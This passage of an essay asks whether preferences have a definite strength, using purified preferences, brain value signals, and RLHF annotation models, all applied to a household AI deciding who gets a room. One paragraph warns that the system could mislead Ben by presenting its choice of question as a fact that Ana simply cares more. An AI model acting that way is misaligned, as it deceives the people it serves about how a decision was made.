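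They imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that information may not determine how much health should count against pleasure. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner can take whichever is more prominent without any error in reasoning, so perfect reasoning need not reveal a preference that was hidden in Joe.

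The same objection applies to Bleichrodt's correction. According to the theory behind it, people respond more to a rise from a 99 per cent chance to certainty than to a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. The correction treats this as an error in handling probabilities. But people who answer Allais's questions are told the probabilities. They behave as if they had miscalculated, but that doesn't show they were trying to do the calculation.

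Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he would rather have fruit. Infante and colleagues answered that Joe may regret the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but when he is in the cafeteria he would regret having to eat the fruit. Asking him which situation reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on the situation too. Joe's regret might show that he prefers fruit, but it would be a poor guide to how strongly he prefers it, which stake weighting also requires.

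*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in another way. It defines a person's purified preferences as those of a version of the person whose attitudes are consistent but otherwise as close as possible to the actual ones. Consistency is a relation between attitudes, whatever mental process produced them, so this definition doesn't need the inner agent. But the paper acknowledges that several consistent versions could be equally close. The casino player, for example, had several ways to remove his reversal. Unless we can say which change is smallest, the definition doesn't give him a single set of preferences.

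Purified preferences also raise the question of why anyone should satisfy the preferences of a person who doesn't exist. The paper's answer is that these preferences can be evidence of what is good for the actual person, even though satisfying them isn't what makes that person's life go well. This is a reasonable defence of using them, but it makes them evidence about welfare, which may differ from how much the person cares. Someone can care intensely about a stranger's welfare, or about a cause that won't benefit them personally.

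We can also keep the idea of a true preference and accept that it depends on context. Joe might truly prefer cake when he is hungry and fruit when he is not. This seems harmless when the preference depends on hunger, but less so when it depends on the position of a plate. If Ana's true strength of preference changed whenever someone reworded the question, a system could report it accurately each time and still have no single figure to use.

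Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of the same methods, which they call regularisation. An economist whose model requires everyone to have one home may pick an address for a person with two, without claiming to have discovered which is the real one. A doctor who needs to make an urgent decision could fit a consistent model to a patient's conflicting answers. The household system could do the same with Ana's answers, as long as it didn't present the result as a discovery about her.

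### Value in the brain

Brain activity might provide the independent standard that behaviour lacks. In 2012 the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain represents the value of different rewards on a common scale. They combined 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, was associated with value across types of reward. They suggested that this activity could become a tool for measuring preferences.

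Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed this interpretation in 2021. Economists infer value from choices, so brain activity connected with something else that affects choice, such as attention, can look like a value signal. People and animals may also be able to choose without computing values, by following simple rules or learning directly what to do in a given situation. Hayden and Niv therefore proposed that the brain doesn't normally choose by representing value on a common numerical scale.

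Even if Levy and Glimcher are right that the brain has a common scale for value, that would not settle how much Ana cares. Researchers identify value signals by checking them against people's choices or ratings, so they can't simply use the signals to decide whether choices are more accurate than prices. The brain might also compute a different value for each task, in which case her preference would be constructed even though each value was on the same scale.

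The number might not have a fixed unit either. In 2009 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa found that value-related neurons in monkeys adapt to the range of values on offer, so the same increase in value changes their firing less when the range is wide. Comparing Ana with Ben would be harder still, because two people with equal brain activity might not care equally.

If Hayden and Niv are right, that would count against only one version of the definite-strength view, in which the strength is a stored number that a scanner could read. There could still be a fact about how much someone cares. A country's inflation rate summarises real changes in prices even though no shopkeeper computes it, and it depends partly on which goods statisticians include. How much Ana cares could likewise summarise many things she would do and feel, and depend partly on which of them we count.

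Later work suggests how brain recordings might help to identify errors. In 2022 Weikang Shi, Sébastien Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa reported on monkeys choosing between juices offered either together or one after the other. When the offers came one after the other, the monkeys chose less accurately and were biased towards both the second offer and the juice they generally preferred. Using the recordings, the researchers traced the loss of accuracy to weaker value signals, and the bias towards the second offer to the stage at which the monkeys compared the two.

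This comes closer to a theory of which measure is wrong, because it traces different errors to different stages of a decision. But it compares two ways of choosing, not choosing with pricing, and it concerns familiar juices. It also assumes that the neural activity represents value, which Hayden and Niv question. Researchers would need to find a similar signal for unfamiliar things and show that it stayed the same while people's prices and choices diverged.

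### When asking shapes the answer

If people construct the strength of their preferences when asked, a system that asks Ana how much she cares is like MacLean's doctor, who helps to shape a patient's preference while trying to respect it. MacLean therefore thought informed consent required more discussion than doctors usually allow. Slovic suggests that doctor and patient could weigh reasons together until the patient has a rationale for the decision, which might also protect the patient from regret. He adds that quite different justifications could be equally legitimate if people reach them thoughtfully.

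A doctor helps one patient, but the household system has to decide between two people, which creates an additional problem. Suppose the system asks Ana what she would do in the study, and she remembers an exam she has to prepare for. Her price may rise from $80 to $150 for a good reason. But if the system doesn't ask Ben a similar question, it has favoured her. Asking both of them the same question doesn't guarantee fairness either, because it may help one more than the other.

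In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgments can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is a useful way to think about what such answers are for.

On the extension model, annotators apply the developers' preferences to cases the developers have no time to judge, so the developers can overrule them. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT project this way in 2022, and they generally screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. On the evidence model, annotators provide information about a separate question, such as whether a medical dose is safe or what a community finds offensive. On the authority model, a representative group of annotators has some right to decide what the system should do.

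Coyne doesn't discuss constructed preferences, but the distinction helps show what changes if the constructive view is right. If Ana's preference had no strength before the question, her answer can't be evidence of that strength. It may still be evidence of her basic values, or of which decisions she would accept. Coyne argues that when reasonable people go on disagreeing and neither the facts nor the community's standards can resolve the question, the evidence model is out of place, which leaves extension and authority.

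Extension fits the household poorly, since the room should not go to whoever the developer would favour. Even for companies, it moves the problem to the developers, who may construct their own preferences when they write instructions. Authority fits better. Under it, Ana's answer would count because she lives there and has a right to a say, just as a vote counts without measuring anything that existed before the election.

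Coyne suggests that questions can invoke people's authority by stating how the answers will be used. If Ana is helping to make a decision, she should know that her answer could determine who gets the room. But this knowledge gives her a reason to exaggerate. A researcher seeking evidence might therefore prefer to hide the question's purpose, which someone who accepts Ana's authority can't easily justify. Designers need to decide whether to treat her answer as evidence or as an exercise of authority before they can decide how to ask for it.

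Coyne also warns that developers may appear to hand responsibility to annotators while keeping control of the process. The household system could do something similar by telling Ben that Ana simply cared more, when asking a different question would have favoured him. It would then be presenting its choice of method as a fact about the two of them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger change. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that some values may have no common measure. It says AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Ana and Ben, for example, could agree that the system should propose a timetable for sharing the room and explain its reasons, rather than calculate who cares more.

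Construction can affect this approach too, because people's views about a fair standard can depend on how someone describes it. A confident negotiator may also get better terms. But the household would not need to establish exactly how much each person cares in every conflict. Ana and Ben could still agree to use stake weighting for some decisions.

### Reasons to use constructed answers

A constructed answer can still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can defensibly train a model on a weak preference, such as when an annotator picks one response over another in 75 per cent of contexts. They distinguish this from cases where the annotator has no preference, or where the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Ana's price may similarly vary because she thinks about her exam on some days and about Ben's disappointment on others.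 Both matter to her, so her average price over those days would reflect something she cares about, even if it didn't reveal a pre-existing price.

A system that refuses to use constructed answers about how much people care has to decide in some other way, perhaps by giving everyone an equal vote or by tossing a coin. Those rules are sometimes fairer, but they treat a mild wish and a desperate need alike. If Ben needed the room to store medical equipment, it would be strange to ignore this because the exact price he named depended on how the question was asked. The system could act on the large difference between his need and a mild wish without claiming to have measured it precisely.

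People also construct many of the preferences they later live by. Someone choosing a career may not know what she wants until she has talked it over with friends, and we don't usually dismiss her decision for that reason. It matters more whether she understood the options and was free to disagree. Fischhoff and colleagues note that the cues people rely on may be helpful, manipulative or unrelated to their interests. They add that people are more likely to learn what they want if they understand what is shaping their answers.

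The household system could therefore show Ana that her rating of 9 suggested she cared more than Ben, while her price of $80 suggested she cared less, and show Ben the same conflict in his answers. Each could revise either answer and give reasons. If the ratings still favoured Ana and the prices still favoured Ben, further questions might produce a result only because the system kept asking. The system could tell them it had no good basis for saying who cared more, and suggest alternating weeks.
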